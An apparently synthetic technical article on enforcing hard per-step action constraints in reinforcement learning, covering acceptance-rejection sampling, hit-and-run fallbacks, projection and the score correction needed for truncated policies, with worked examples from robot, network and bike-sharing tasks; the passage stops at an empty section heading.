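# Enforcing hard action constraints in reinforcement learning: acceptance-rejection sampling, augmented decision processes and projection

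## Hard limits on actions, and how they differ from penalties

Action-constrained reinforcement learning is a form of reinforcement learning (the training of a controller by trial and error) in which every action that the controller executes must lie in a set of allowed actions. The rule applies from the first step of training, not only to the finished controller. A simulated robot arm called Reacher makes a small example. The arm has two joints, and at every step the controller chooses the torques a₁ and a₂ that turn them, each between −1 and 1, so as to bring the tip of the arm to a target. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, added a limit on the two torques together:

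a₁² + a₂² ≤ 0.05

The allowed pairs form a disc of radius 0.22 inside a square with sides of length 2. The disc fills about 4% of the square, so a controller that starts by choosing torques uniformly at random breaks the limit in about 96% of steps. On a physical arm, any of those steps might damage a joint.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The *state* s is the information the controller bases its choice on. For the arm, this is the joint angles and speeds and the target's position. The *action* a is the pair of torques. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward* r, which might grow as the tip nears the target. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the process is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). A *policy* π assigns to each state either a single action or a probability distribution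 over actions, written π(a|s). Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected *return*, the sum Σₜ γᵗrₜ over all steps t. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

The *Q function* Q(s, a; π) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

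Q(s, a; π) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′; π)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π chooses there. Actor-critic algorithms train two neural networks side by side. The *actor* represents the policy, and the *critic* estimates Q, with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as its training target. The actor then shifts towards actions to which the critic gives higher values. Many of these algorithms also keep past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* and draw batches from it for their updates, so that one experience can serve many times.

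*Soft actor-critic* (SAC), the actor-critic algorithm that matters most for what follows, adds a bonus αH(π(·|s)) to the reward at every step. The entropy H measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, and α sets the bonus's weight. The bonus keeps the policy trying varied actions instead of settling early on one. For each component of the action, SAC's actor outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution, draws a number from it, and passes that number through the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any real number into the interval from −1 to 1. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* that this squashing enforces a separate limit on each component, known as a box constraint, but cannot handle a limit that ties the components together, such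 as a ceiling on their weighted sum. Squashing alone therefore does not enforce the robot arm's disc constraint, which ties its two torques together.

### The action-constrained decision process

Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, describe the setting as a tuple (S, A, P, γ, r, C). S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P the probabilities of the next state, γ the discount factor and r the reward. The constraints add C, which assigns to each state s a *feasible set* C(s) of allowed actions. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that put all their probability on actions in C(s) in every state.

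Hung and colleagues require that C(s) is never empty, since otherwise a method would have no allowed action to select, but they assume nothing about its shape. Earlier work usually made stronger assumptions. Lin and colleagues assume that C(s) is compact and convex, and Kasaura and colleagues assume that it is known in advance and described by linear or convex constraints. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Obstacles can easily make C(s) non-convex. For example, a vehicle that can pass a post on the left or on the right has two allowed ranges of steering angle, and steering midway between them leads into the post. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff treat such disjoint sets explicitly in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025). The ability to handle these sets is one of the main differences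 between enforcement methods.

Most of the experiments in this field use a small stock of constraints, many of which go back to Lin and colleagues. One kind limits the power of a robot's joints. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six driven joints, the limit is

Σᵢ |wᵢaᵢ| ≤ 20,

where aᵢ is the torque on joint i and wᵢ its angular velocity. Because the velocities belong to the state, the feasible set changes from step to step. If all six joints turn at speed 10, the absolute torques may sum to at most 2, although the box constraint alone would allow 6. At speed 2 they could sum to 10, more than the box ever permits, and the power limit has no effect. A one-legged hopping robot has a variant, Σᵢ max(wᵢaᵢ, 0) ≤ 10, which counts only the joints whose torque acts in the direction of their motion.

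Communication networks supply a second kind. Lin and colleagues simulate the NSFNET backbone, an early American research network, with three flows of packets and three candidate paths for each, so that an action consists of nine sending rates. Every link j carries at most 50 packets per second:

Σ aᵢ ≤ 50, summed over all paths i that use link j.

Traffic on a link is limited because, as it approaches the link's capacity, delay grows rapidly and the link drops most of its packets. Hung and colleagues also built a larger version with 20 flows over 30 links. Each link adds one linear inequality, so the feasible set is a polytope, a region with flat faces.

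The third kind concerns the allocation of bicycles to the stations of a sharing scheme. In the small version of Lin and colleagues, 90 bicycles go to three stations:

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 90, with 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ 35.

Since two full stations hold only 70, each station must receive at least 20. Hung and colleagues use a looser form, |a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 90| ≤ 5 with aᵢ ≤ 40. A method that works by random draws needs this tolerance, because three numbers drawn from a continuous distribution sum to exactly 90 with probability zero. Training can raise the probability that they sum to between 85 and 95.

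### Three different aims

A designer who wants to keep the arm within its torque limit could subtract a *penalty* from the reward whenever the arm exceeds it. The learner then maximises task reward minus penalty, so it can still benefit from breaking the limit if the gain is larger than the penalty. If a forbidden torque gains 2 units of return in some state and the penalty is 1, the best policy breaks the limit there. A penalty of 5 reverses that choice, but the learner still receives the penalty only after it has executed the forbidden action. A squashed Gaussian policy such as SAC's also gives every region of the box some positive probability, so a larger penalty can make forbidden actions less likely but can't reduce their probability to zero.

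*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports that methods that weigh reward against cost with a multiplier usually produce unsafe policies when the penalty is small, and policies so cautious that they hardly do the task when it is large. Lin and colleagues tested a penalty proportional to how far an action lay outside the feasible set. In the network task, it moved the actor's raw outputs towards the set under only some random seeds. In a bicycle task with five stations, the outputs broke the limits about as often with the penalty as without it.

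A *constrained MDP* separates the violations from the reward. Each step has a cost c(s, a), for instance 1 for a forbidden action and 0 otherwise, and the policy must maximise return subject to

E[Σₜ γᵗc(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

or to a similar limit on the average cost per step. The designer now sets a tolerable amount of cost d instead of guessing a price, and this suits costs that really do accumulate. Wagner and colleagues give the example of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out.

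Limiting the expected cost does not guarantee that a policy will never break a limit. A policy that chooses a forbidden action in 1% of its steps exactly meets an average-cost limit of 0.01 and, with γ = 0.99, a discounted limit of d = 1. Yet it makes about ten violations in an episode of 1,000 steps and about 10,000 in a training run of a million steps. If the violations occur independently, only about one episode in 23,000 has none (a probability of 0.99 to the power 1,000). A policy that obeys the limit throughout 99 episodes and breaks it at every step of the hundredth has the same average.

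Theorists have tightened the constrained MDP in several ways, but some stricter-sounding versions still permit individual violations. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a version in which the total discounted cost of an episode must stay under the limit with probability one. This rules out rare episodes with very high costs, but a policy may still take forbidden actions as long as their total cost stays under the limit. Guarantees about learning have a similar gap. An algorithm can have zero "soft" violation, in which episodes under the limit offset episodes over it, while its "hard" violation, which counts only the overshoots, grows in proportion to the number of episodes. This happens, for example, if the limit is 10 and episode costs alternate between 0 and 20. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves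 bounds on cumulative violation and states that they do not imply safety in each episode during learning.

In theory, setting d = 0 turns a limit on expected cost into a hard limit. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. In practice, algorithms have trouble reaching zero cost by gradient steps. Wagner and colleagues tested ten existing algorithms and their own with d = 0 on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for which researchers commonly use a limit of 25. No algorithm came near perfect safety on the harder tasks. When a simulated car had to reach goals among hazards, the safest algorithm finished 89% of its episodes without a violation, but its average reward was negative. Their own method earned a positive reward and finished 66% of its episodes without a violation. They attribute part of the shortfall to rare cost signals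 and to noise in gradients estimated from finite samples, and they recommend additional safeguards at deployment.

A *per-step limit* instead requires that aₜ ∈ C(sₜ) at every step t, with probability one. The natural way to meet it is to have a separate routine test whether each action the policy proposes lies in C(sₜ), and send the action to the motors only if it passes. For the arm, the test takes two multiplications, an addition and a comparison. The check works even with an untrained policy, because the guarantee does not depend on what the policy has learned.

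Two experiments measured how often such a check would have to correct the actions of an algorithm for constrained MDPs. Lin and colleagues took FOCOPS, one of the ten algorithms in the Safety Gymnasium comparison, and recast the power limit of HalfCheetah as a long-run cost. Its raw outputs broke the limit in about 15% of steps during training, compared with more than 75% for SAC and two other algorithms that received no cost signal. Hung and colleagues later measured the *valid action rate* of FOCOPS, the share of a policy's raw outputs that are feasible before any correction, in eight tasks. It ranged from 0.16 in the larger bicycle task to 0.87 in Reacher. Both teams corrected infeasible outputs before execution, so none reached the environment. Hung and colleagues conclude that action constraints call for fundamentally different solutions from constrained MDPs. Results for a single algorithm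 are weak evidence for such a general claim, but it is also supported by the fact that a policy can meet a limit on average cost while some of its individual actions are infeasible.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to constrained MDPs, because they need less information. An algorithm that learns from costs can start without knowing which actions are dangerous, whereas a per-step check needs C(s) in advance, and its guarantee depends on that set being accurate. Suppose the joints of HalfCheetah turn at speed 10 while the sensors report 8. The check then lets the torques sum to 2.5, and the true power is 25 instead of 20. Rounding can cause similar errors at the edge of the set. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, warns that small numerical errors can turn a safe action into an unsafe one. A feasible set can also limit torque correctly without accounting for the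 states that the torque leads to, unless its designer has derived it from a prediction of later states.

A test by itself only refuses actions, and the controller must still do something at every step. Methods for supplying a feasible action fall into three families:

- *Redrawing* discards an infeasible action and draws again from the policy until a feasible one appears, as in ARAM, the method of Hung and colleagues, which also penalises the discarded draws in training.
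- *Projection* replaces an infeasible action by the nearest feasible one.
- *Mapping* transforms every output of the policy so that it lands inside the feasible set, as *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) does for actions with limits both on their size and on their change from one step to the next.

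## Drawing allowed actions by acceptance and rejection

A controller that redraws until it finds a feasible action is carrying out acceptance-rejection sampling, a classical method for drawing from a distribution that offers no direct way to do so. The general method needs a *target* density f, which the samples should follow, and a *proposal* density g, from which a computer can draw easily. It also needs a constant M large enough that M·g(a) ≥ f(a) for every a. The sampler then repeats two steps:

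1. Draw a candidate a from g.
2. Accept it with probability f(a) / (M·g(a)). Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

The condition on M keeps the ratio in step 2 from exceeding one.

Accepted candidates follow f because g cancels. In any one round, the probability that the candidate falls in a small region da around a and also passes step 2 is

g(a) da × f(a) / (M·g(a)) = f(a) da / M.

Since f integrates to one, adding this up over all a gives 1/M, the probability that a round ends in acceptance. Dividing the quantity for the region by 1/M gives f(a) da, the probability of the region under f. Failed rounds do not affect the result because each round starts with an independent draw. On average, the sampler needs M rounds per accepted candidate.

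The vehicle that can pass a post on either side might have a policy that steers left with probability 0.3, straight ahead (into the post) with 0.5 and right with 0.2. If the target is to choose left and right equally often, the smallest possible M is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The sampler then accepts a left turn with probability 0.5/(2.5 × 0.3) = 2/3, a right turn always, and straight ahead never. Each round produces a left turn with probability 0.2 and a right turn with probability 0.2, so 40% of rounds succeed, or 1/M.

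### The truncated policy as the target

Hung and colleagues use the *proposal policy* π, the unconstrained policy that the network represents, as g. They leave the choice of f open, as long as f gives no probability to actions outside C(s). The most convenient choice is the *truncated policy*

π†(a|s) = π(a|s) / Z for a in C(s), and 0 elsewhere,

where Z is the probability that one draw from π lands in C(s). The ratio f/g then equals 1/Z everywhere in C(s), so the smallest possible M is also 1/Z. In step 2 the acceptance probability becomes (1/Z)/(1/Z) = 1 for a feasible candidate and 0 for an infeasible one.

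The sampler therefore accepts the first feasible candidate, and it only needs a test of whether a candidate lies in C(s). This lets C(s) have any shape, including separate pieces. The sampler doesn't have to calculate Z, which for most feasible sets is an integral without a closed formula. That difficulty returns in training, because the gradient of the truncated policy involves Z. In the vehicle example, the truncated policy steers left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, keeping the original ratio of 3 to 2.

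Hung and colleagues also tested a target with heavier tails, a Student-t distribution built from the mean and standard deviation that the network outputs and restricted to C(s). Its density falls off more slowly away from its centre, so the controller tries unusual actions more often. They report slightly better performance, especially early in training, and conclude that ARAM is not very sensitive to the choice of target.

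The heavier tails require extra draws, because the sampler must now reject some feasible candidates too. In one dimension, within two standard deviations of the centre, a Student-t density with 5 degrees of freedom is at most 1.2 times the Gaussian density with the same centre and scale. The ratio rises to 3.9 at three standard deviations and 38 at four. Hung and colleagues treat the extra factor in M as a constant set by the degrees of freedom, but it must also grow with the number of standard deviations the feasible set spans. If that number has no limit, no finite M exists.

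### How many draws it takes

With the truncated policy as target, each draw succeeds with the *acceptance probability* p(s), which is the same number as Z. The draws are independent, so the number N of draws up to the first success has a geometric distribution:

P(N = k) = (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ p, with mean 1/p.

The probability that k draws all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ.

For an untrained policy that draws both of Reacher's torques uniformly, p is the share of the square that the disc fills, about 0.039. The sampler needs about 25 draws on average, and the probability that 100 draws all fail is 1.8%. Keeping the risk of failure below one in a million requires a limit of at least 345 draws.

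In the three-station bicycle task, station i has bᵢ = 40 − aᵢ empty docks. The bicycles must total between 85 and 95, so the empty docks must total between 25 and 35. For t up to 40, the points with bᵢ ≥ 0 and a sum of at most t fill a volume of t³/6. The feasible volume is therefore (35³ − 25³)/6 ≈ 4,542 out of 40³ = 64,000, so p ≈ 0.071. A similar calculation for five stations, with 150 bicycles and the same tolerance of 5, gives 0.026. Both figures assume that each action ranges from 0 to 40. Hung and colleagues list only the upper limit, but the number of bicycles cannot be negative.

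The tolerance matters more than the number of stations. If the three numbers had to sum to within 0.5 of 90 instead of within 5, p would fall to 0.007 and the average number of draws would rise from 14 to 142.

The acceptance probability p can also change from one state to the next. In HalfCheetah, uniform draws always satisfy the power limit (p = 1) when all six joints turn at speed 2. At speed 10, p drops to 58/720, or 0.081. At speed 20, the absolute torques may sum to at most 1, so p is only 1/720. A controller that samples quickly while the robot moves slowly can therefore need hundreds of draws when the robot runs.

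The table collects these figures and adds Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose eight torques must satisfy Σ aᵢ² ≤ 2.

| Feasible set, uniform proposals | p | Mean draws | 100 draws all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.039 | 25 | 1.8% |
| Bicycles, three stations | 0.071 | 14 | 0.06% |
| Bicycles, five stations | 0.026 | 39 | 7.5% |
| HalfCheetah, all joints at speed 10 | 0.081 | 12 | 0.02% |
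| HalfCheetah, all joints at speed 20 | 0.0014 | 720 | 87% |
| Ant | 0.22 | 4.5 | practically never |

A Gaussian policy can have a much higher or much lower acceptance probability p than a uniform one. If each of Reacher's torques has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, p is 0.92, ignoring the squashing function, which changes little for torques this small. If the mean of the first torque moves to 0.5, p drops to 0.0018, and the sampler needs more than 500 draws on average. The few accepted candidates lie close together, near the edge of the disc that faces the mean. Hung and colleagues point out that a low acceptance rate also makes the policy cover the feasible set poorly, which lowers its return.

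Such states can be hard to detect from an average acceptance rate. If p is 1 in half of the states and 0.01 in the other half, the average is about 0.5. The sampler then needs an average of 50.5 draws per action, because it needs one draw in half of the states and an average of 100 in the others. If p were 0.5 in every state, it would need an average of two. A high valid action rate over whole episodes therefore doesn't guarantee short waits.

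### The effect of dimension

Suppose the feasible set is a ball and the policy draws uniformly from the smallest cube containing it. In 2 dimensions the ball fills 0.785 of the cube. In 10 dimensions it fills 0.0025, and in 20 dimensions 2.5·10⁻⁸. The average number of draws per accepted action rises from 1.3 to 400 and then to about 41 million. At a million draws per second, a single action in 20 dimensions would take about 40 seconds.

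This happens because the corners of the n-dimensional cube are at distance √n from the centre, or about 4.5 in 20 dimensions, while the faces stay at distance 1. As n grows, almost all of the cube's volume ends up outside the ball.

Still, a high dimension alone does not make p small. Uniform draws satisfy Ant's limit on eight torques more than five times as often as Reacher's limit on two, because Ant's ball has radius √2 and extends beyond the faces of its box. p depends on how much of the policy's probability lies in the feasible set, and training can change that. In the network task with 20 flows, Hung and colleagues report a higher valid action rate for ARAM than for the competing methods, after ARAM's penalties had moved the policy towards the feasible set.

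If C(s) is itself a box and the policy draws each component independently, the sampler has no need to reject anything. Stolz and colleagues note that the truncated policy then splits into separate one-dimensional distributions. For a component with lower limit l and upper limit h, the sampler draws a uniform number y between 0 and 1 and returns

a = F⁻¹(F(l) + y·[F(h) − F(l)]),

where F(x) is the probability that the untruncated component is at most x. For a standard Gaussian restricted to the interval from 1 to 2, y = 0.5 gives a ≈ 1.34. This takes one draw per component however small p is. It fails for Reacher's disc because the limit on one torque there depends on the value of the other.

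### What a redraw costs

Redraws use computation but no environment steps, because the controller tests each candidate before it sends anything to the motors. The network outputs the mean and standard deviation only once per state, and each redraw then needs new random numbers and another membership test. For a polytope with m faces, the test evaluates m inequalities. It takes more computation for a zonotope, the image of a cube under a linear map, where Stolz and colleagues note that the test requires solving a linear program.

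A computer can also draw many candidates at once. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) does this to collect admissible pairs of states and actions. Its sampler proposes a batch, keeps the admissible pairs, and sets the size of the next batch based on how many pairs are still needed. A controller could similarly test 100 candidates in parallel and execute the first feasible one in the order they were drawn. If it instead picked the candidate with the highest estimated value, its actions would no longer follow the truncated policy.

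Batches help less when each draw takes a lot of computation. A flow-matching policy, a kind of generative model now common in robotics, turns random noise into an action by following a learned velocity field, and every redraw repeats that process. In *CS-Pi*, Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026) describe waiting for an accepted draw from such a policy as intractable when safe actions are rare.

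Even when each draw takes little compute, acceptance-rejection sampling can't guarantee an action by a deadline. If the acceptance probability p is positive but less than one, the sampler finishes eventually with probability one, but the chance that k draws all fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, never reaches zero, so no fixed number of draws is certain to suffice. If p is zero, the sampler never finishes. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that the loop could run indefinitely at near-zero acceptance, and expect this mainly early in training, when the random initial policy may be far from the feasible set. A robot that must act every 10 milliseconds can't wait indefinitely, so a practical sampler needs a limit on attempts and a fallback when it reaches that limit.

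### Rejection first, then a random walk

Stolz and colleagues propose a hybrid sampler that makes a limited number of rejection attempts, 100 in their timing experiment, and returns the first feasible candidate. If all attempts fail, it switches to *hit-and-run*, a random walk that stays inside the feasible set. *Excluding the Irrelevant*, an earlier paper by the same group (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024), used this walk for every action.

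The walk starts from a point inside C(s) and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a random direction.
2. Find the two points where the line through the current position in that direction leaves the set.
3. Draw the next position from the policy's density along the line between those two points.

For a Gaussian policy, the density along any line is a one-dimensional Gaussian, so step 3 can use the formula for a single truncated component.

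In the Reacher example, the policy is centred on (0.5, 0) with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each torque. Suppose the walk has reached (0.1, 0) and the random direction is along a₂. The line stays inside the disc for a₂ between −0.2 and 0.2, since 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, so the walk draws the new a₂ from a Gaussian with mean 0, truncated to that interval. A later step along a₁ draws from a Gaussian with mean 0.5, truncated to the disc, which moves the walk towards the disc's right-hand edge. After enough steps, the position behaves like a draw from the truncated policy. Rejection would need over 500 candidates on average to find one allowed action.

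Every position in the walk is feasible, however few steps it takes. The number of steps affects only how closely the positions follow the truncated policy. The 2024 method runs N³ steps before it returns a sample, where N is the number of action components, so it takes 8 steps in 2 dimensions, 216 in 6 and 8,000 in 20.

To compare speeds, Stolz and colleagues generated 1,000 Gaussian distributions truncated to random polytopes in each dimension from 2 to 6, and timed the drawing of ten samples from each distribution. The walk alone had a much higher median time than the other methods, but its times varied less. Rejection alone was usually fast but sometimes took extremely long. The hybrid removed these outliers, and in the lower dimensions it also had a lower median time. Stolz and colleagues recommend the hybrid whenever the feasible set is convex.

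The test distributions covered a balanced range of acceptance probabilities, which favours a method that tries rejection first. With an acceptance probability of 0.001, 100 attempts all fail in 90% of cases, and the sampler must then run the walk as well. Stolz and colleagues accept that training can become slow if the policy often has little probability inside the feasible set. The experiment also stopped at 6 dimensions, so it gives no evidence about action spaces with 20 dimensions, where the walk takes far more steps and rejection is most likely to fail.

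### What the bound on the walk requires

Stolz and colleagues state that the walk converges in O(n³) time for well-conditioned sets, where n is the number of action components. Zhang (2026), in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk*, sets out the result behind this bound. Let the feasible set contain a ball of radius r and fit inside a ball of radius R. Lovász and Vempala proved in 2006 that the walk comes close to the uniform distribution on the set after a number of steps proportional to

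n²(R/r)²,

times a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting distribution and the accuracy required. If R/r grows no faster than √n, this gives n³.

A thin feasible set has a large ratio R/r. The feasible set of the three-station bicycle task is a slab that contains a ball of radius 2.9 and fits inside one of radius 28.6. Its ratio is 9.9, compared with √3 ≈ 1.7, so n²(R/r)² is about 880 instead of 27. Most random directions leave the slab after a short distance, so the walk progresses slowly. Stretching the coordinates can make such a set rounder, but this requires another computation in every state where the set changes shape.

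Zhang's own theorem lowers the dependence on dimension to about n² for convex sets scaled so that a uniform random point varies equally in every direction. It requires a "warm" start, meaning a starting distribution whose density never exceeds a fixed multiple of the target's, so it does not cover a walk that starts from a single point. But Lovász and Vempala proved that hit-and-run has polynomial running time from any interior point. *Hit-and-run mixing via localization schemes* (2022) contrasts this with the ball walk, a related method that takes small steps and mixes slowly from a corner.

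These theorems support hit-and-run as a fallback, but they do not certify a particular controller. They bound the number of steps only up to constant factors, so n³ steps may not be enough, and each step requires finding two boundary points. The n³ and n² bounds also apply to uniform targets (Zhang extends the n² bound to exponential densities), whereas a policy is usually a truncated Gaussian. Zhang mentions earlier work that extends the walk to log-concave densities, which include Gaussians on convex sets, but the same step counts do not automatically apply there.

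### Sets that are not convex

Hit-and-run relies on convexity, because each step may land anywhere between the two ends of the line. If the vehicle is in the left-hand gap and the line runs through the post to the right-hand gap, a point drawn between the line's two outermost feasible points may hit the post.

When the allowed actions form a union of separate convex pieces, Stolz and colleagues first choose a piece, with probability proportional to the policy's probability Zᵢ inside it, and then sample within that piece. If the policy gives 0.3 to the left gap and 0.2 to the right, the sampler chooses left with probability 0.6. Unlike plain rejection, this procedure requires each Zᵢ, and it usually has to approximate them for pieces other than boxes. An error in Zᵢ makes the vehicle pass the post on one side too often, but can't make the vehicle hit it.

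For other non-convex sets, Stolz and colleagues see rejection sampling as the main option. They still advise limiting the number of attempts and using a *fallback action*, one known to be feasible, if every attempt fails.

### The bias of a fallback action

A fallback action keeps the guarantee of feasibility and meets the deadline, but it changes the policy. With a limit of k attempts, the controller in effect follows a mixture:

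- with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, it executes a draw from the truncated policy;
- with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, it executes the fallback.

The weight of the fallback, meaning the share of steps that use it, measures the bias and depends heavily on p. With uniform proposals and a limit of 100, this share is 1.8% for Reacher, 7.5% for the five-station bicycle task and 78% for the unit ball in 10 dimensions, where the fallback therefore determines most of the behaviour. Because p varies with the state, the bias is concentrated in the states where the policy fits the constraints worst, and a learner that calculates its updates as if every action came from the truncated policy will be wrong most often there. The hybrid sampler avoids most of this bias because its fallback approximates the same truncated policy.

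Other fallbacks change the distribution in different ways. *Excluding the Irrelevant* includes a comparison method that replaces any infeasible action with a uniform draw from the feasible set. This is equivalent to allowing one attempt before a random fallback, so at p = 0.04 the action is drawn uniformly instead of from the policy in 96% of steps. Hung and colleagues add a projection step when they test ARAM and the methods they compare it with. Projection moves an infeasible action to the boundary of the feasible set, where a truncated continuous policy has probability zero.

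Bhattacharya and colleagues use a loop that resembles rejection sampling and can end with a projection. If a draw is unsafe, their sampler projects it onto the safe set, adds noise in proportion to the distance moved, and runs the policy again from there. The loop stops when a draw lies within a small tolerance of the safe set or after a maximum number of rounds. In the second case, the sampler can project the last draw and execute the result. A draw accepted within the tolerance may still lie slightly outside the safe set, so a strict per-step limit would require a safety margin at least as large as the tolerance.

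All of these schemes need a way to find at least one feasible action in every state. This is easy in the standard tasks, where zero torque satisfies every torque and power limit, zero traffic satisfies the link capacities, and 30 bicycles at each station satisfy the bicycle limits. Among moving obstacles, finding one can be as hard as the original problem. A feasible action may also be a poor choice for the task. For example, the hopping robot meets its power limit with zero torque but is likely to fall over.

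## Computing policy gradients when actions have been rejected

A sampler that discards infeasible draws executes actions from the truncated policy π†, while the network still outputs the proposal policy π. This difference matters in training. Policy gradient algorithms move the network's parameters in the direction

E[A(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)],

averaged over the states and actions that the controller meets. The *score* ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of action a. The *advantage* A(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus the policy's average Q value in state s. The update therefore makes better-than-average actions more likely and the others less likely. The formula requires the score of the policy that actually chose the actions. After rejection that policy is π†, so the correct score is ∇log π†.

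### Masking discrete actions

If the controller chooses from a finite list of actions, the truncated policy is easy to compute. The network outputs a number, called a *logit*, for each action, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum to obtain probabilities. *Invalid action masking* replaces the logits of forbidden actions with a large negative number, such as −10⁸, before the softmax. The forbidden actions then have practically zero probability, and the probabilities of the allowed actions keep their proportions and sum to one. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proved that masking yields a valid policy gradient for the masked policy. Systems that play StarCraft II and Dota 2 were already using it by then.

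Their example has four actions with equal logits. Without a mask, the score of the first action is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If the third action is forbidden, the masked score is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the update does not change the forbidden action's logit.

Suppose a program samples with the mask but computes the score without it, and every allowed action has an estimated advantage of +1. The masked scores average to zero over the allowed actions, so the correct update is zero on average. The unmasked scores average to (0.08, 0.08, −0.25, 0.08), so the program's update lowers the forbidden logit on average. If every estimate is −1 instead, the update raises that logit, although the allowed actions are still equally good.

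Huang and Ontañón tested this mistake, which they call naive masking, in a small real-time strategy game where a worker harvests resources. They used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that discourages large policy changes in one update. On a 4×4 map, the agent reached a return of 40 after 9% of training with correct masking and 12% with naive masking. On a 24×24 map, reaching that return took 18% and 49% of training. The policy also changed far more between updates with naive masking, though its final return on the 4×4 map was higher (60 against 40). Each figure averages only four runs.

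The same experiment also tested penalizing invalid actions instead of masking them. On maps of 10×10 and larger, no penalty size gave an average return above 1, while correct masking reached 40 on every map. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) identifies a mechanism that can make training without masks difficult. An update that makes an invalid action less likely in one state also changes network features shared with other states, which can suppress the action in unvisited states where it is valid.

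Masking requires testing every action in every state. Butbaia, Orland and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sparse-Reward Search in Commutative Algebra*, used masks to search for rare algebraic objects and found that training remained stable. Their main difficulty was the computation needed for the membership tests, which they spread over several processor cores. When actions are continuous, a program cannot list them and so cannot test each one.

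### The missing term for continuous actions

In general, the log-probability density of an executed action is

log π†(a|s) = log π(a|s) − log Z,

where Z is the probability that one draw from π is feasible. Z depends on the network's parameters, so its gradient belongs in the score. C(s) does not depend on the parameters, so the gradient can move inside the integral:

∇log Z = (1/Z) ∫ ∇π(a|s) da = ∫ (π(a|s)/Z) ∇log π(a|s) da,

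with both integrals over C(s). Since π/Z is the truncated policy, the last expression is an average under π†. The correct score is therefore

∇log π†(a|s) = ∇log π(a|s) − E[∇log π(a′|s)], with a′ drawn from π†.

In words, the correction subtracts the average score of the feasible actions.

A one-dimensional example shows how large this correction can be. Let π be a Gaussian with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and let only actions a ≥ 0 be feasible. Then Z ≈ 0.023, and the truncated policy has mean 0.373. For a standard deviation of 1, the score with respect to the Gaussian's mean is a minus that mean. If the controller executes a = 0.3, the two versions are:

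- uncorrected: 0.3 − (−2) = +2.3;
- correct: 2.3 − 2.373 = −0.073.

If the action turned out well, the uncorrected update raises the mean sharply, whereas the correct one lowers it slightly. Moving the mean from −2 to −1.9 confirms the sign. The Gaussian's own density at 0.3 rises from 0.028 to 0.035, but Z rises by a larger proportion, so the truncated density falls from 1.245 to 1.235. A higher mean makes larger feasible actions more likely and 0.3 less likely.

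### When the error cancels

The uncorrected gradient can be correct on average. In a given state, the omitted term contributes the average advantage of the executed actions times their average uncorrected score. If the advantages average exactly zero under π† in that state, the contribution is zero, and the errors for individual actions cancel. In the Gaussian example, the average uncorrected score is 2.37, so an error of 0.1 in the estimated average advantage adds an error of 0.237 to the gradient. Learned critics routinely make such errors, especially early in training.

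*Importance weights*, a common remedy for sampling from the wrong distribution, don't help here. The weight is the ratio of the two densities, π(a|s)/π†(a|s), which equals Z for every feasible action. It therefore shrinks the whole gradient in state s without changing its direction.

Experimental evidence comes from language models, which often generate text from a truncated distribution that keeps only the most probable next tokens (words or parts of words). Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, studied models that learned from such samples with the untruncated score. Importance weights left 98% of the resulting drift in the policy's entropy in place. In a 9-billion-parameter model, renormalising the learner's probabilities over the tokens that truncation kept, the correction derived above, raised held-out accuracy by 8.8 points after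 ten training steps. Shifting the advantages to average zero over all the tokens in each group of responses, which gives longer responses more weight, raised it by 8.2 points. Neither change made a difference when the sampler did not truncate.

The shift is a weaker remedy than those two similar gains suggest. In 100-step runs on a smaller model, it only delayed an entropy explosion. Advantages that average zero over all the tokens in a group may not average zero in each state. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, reach a related conclusion for importance weights clipped to a fixed range. If the weights apply to single tokens, subtracting the group's mean reward without also subtracting the mean score generally leaves a bias.

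*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two ways to avoid the mismatch between the sampler and the learner. The learner can apply the sampler's mask again, or the sampler can sample without truncation, as it did in the paper's experiments. A controller with forbidden actions must truncate, so it needs the corrected score.

### Rejection with a validity oracle

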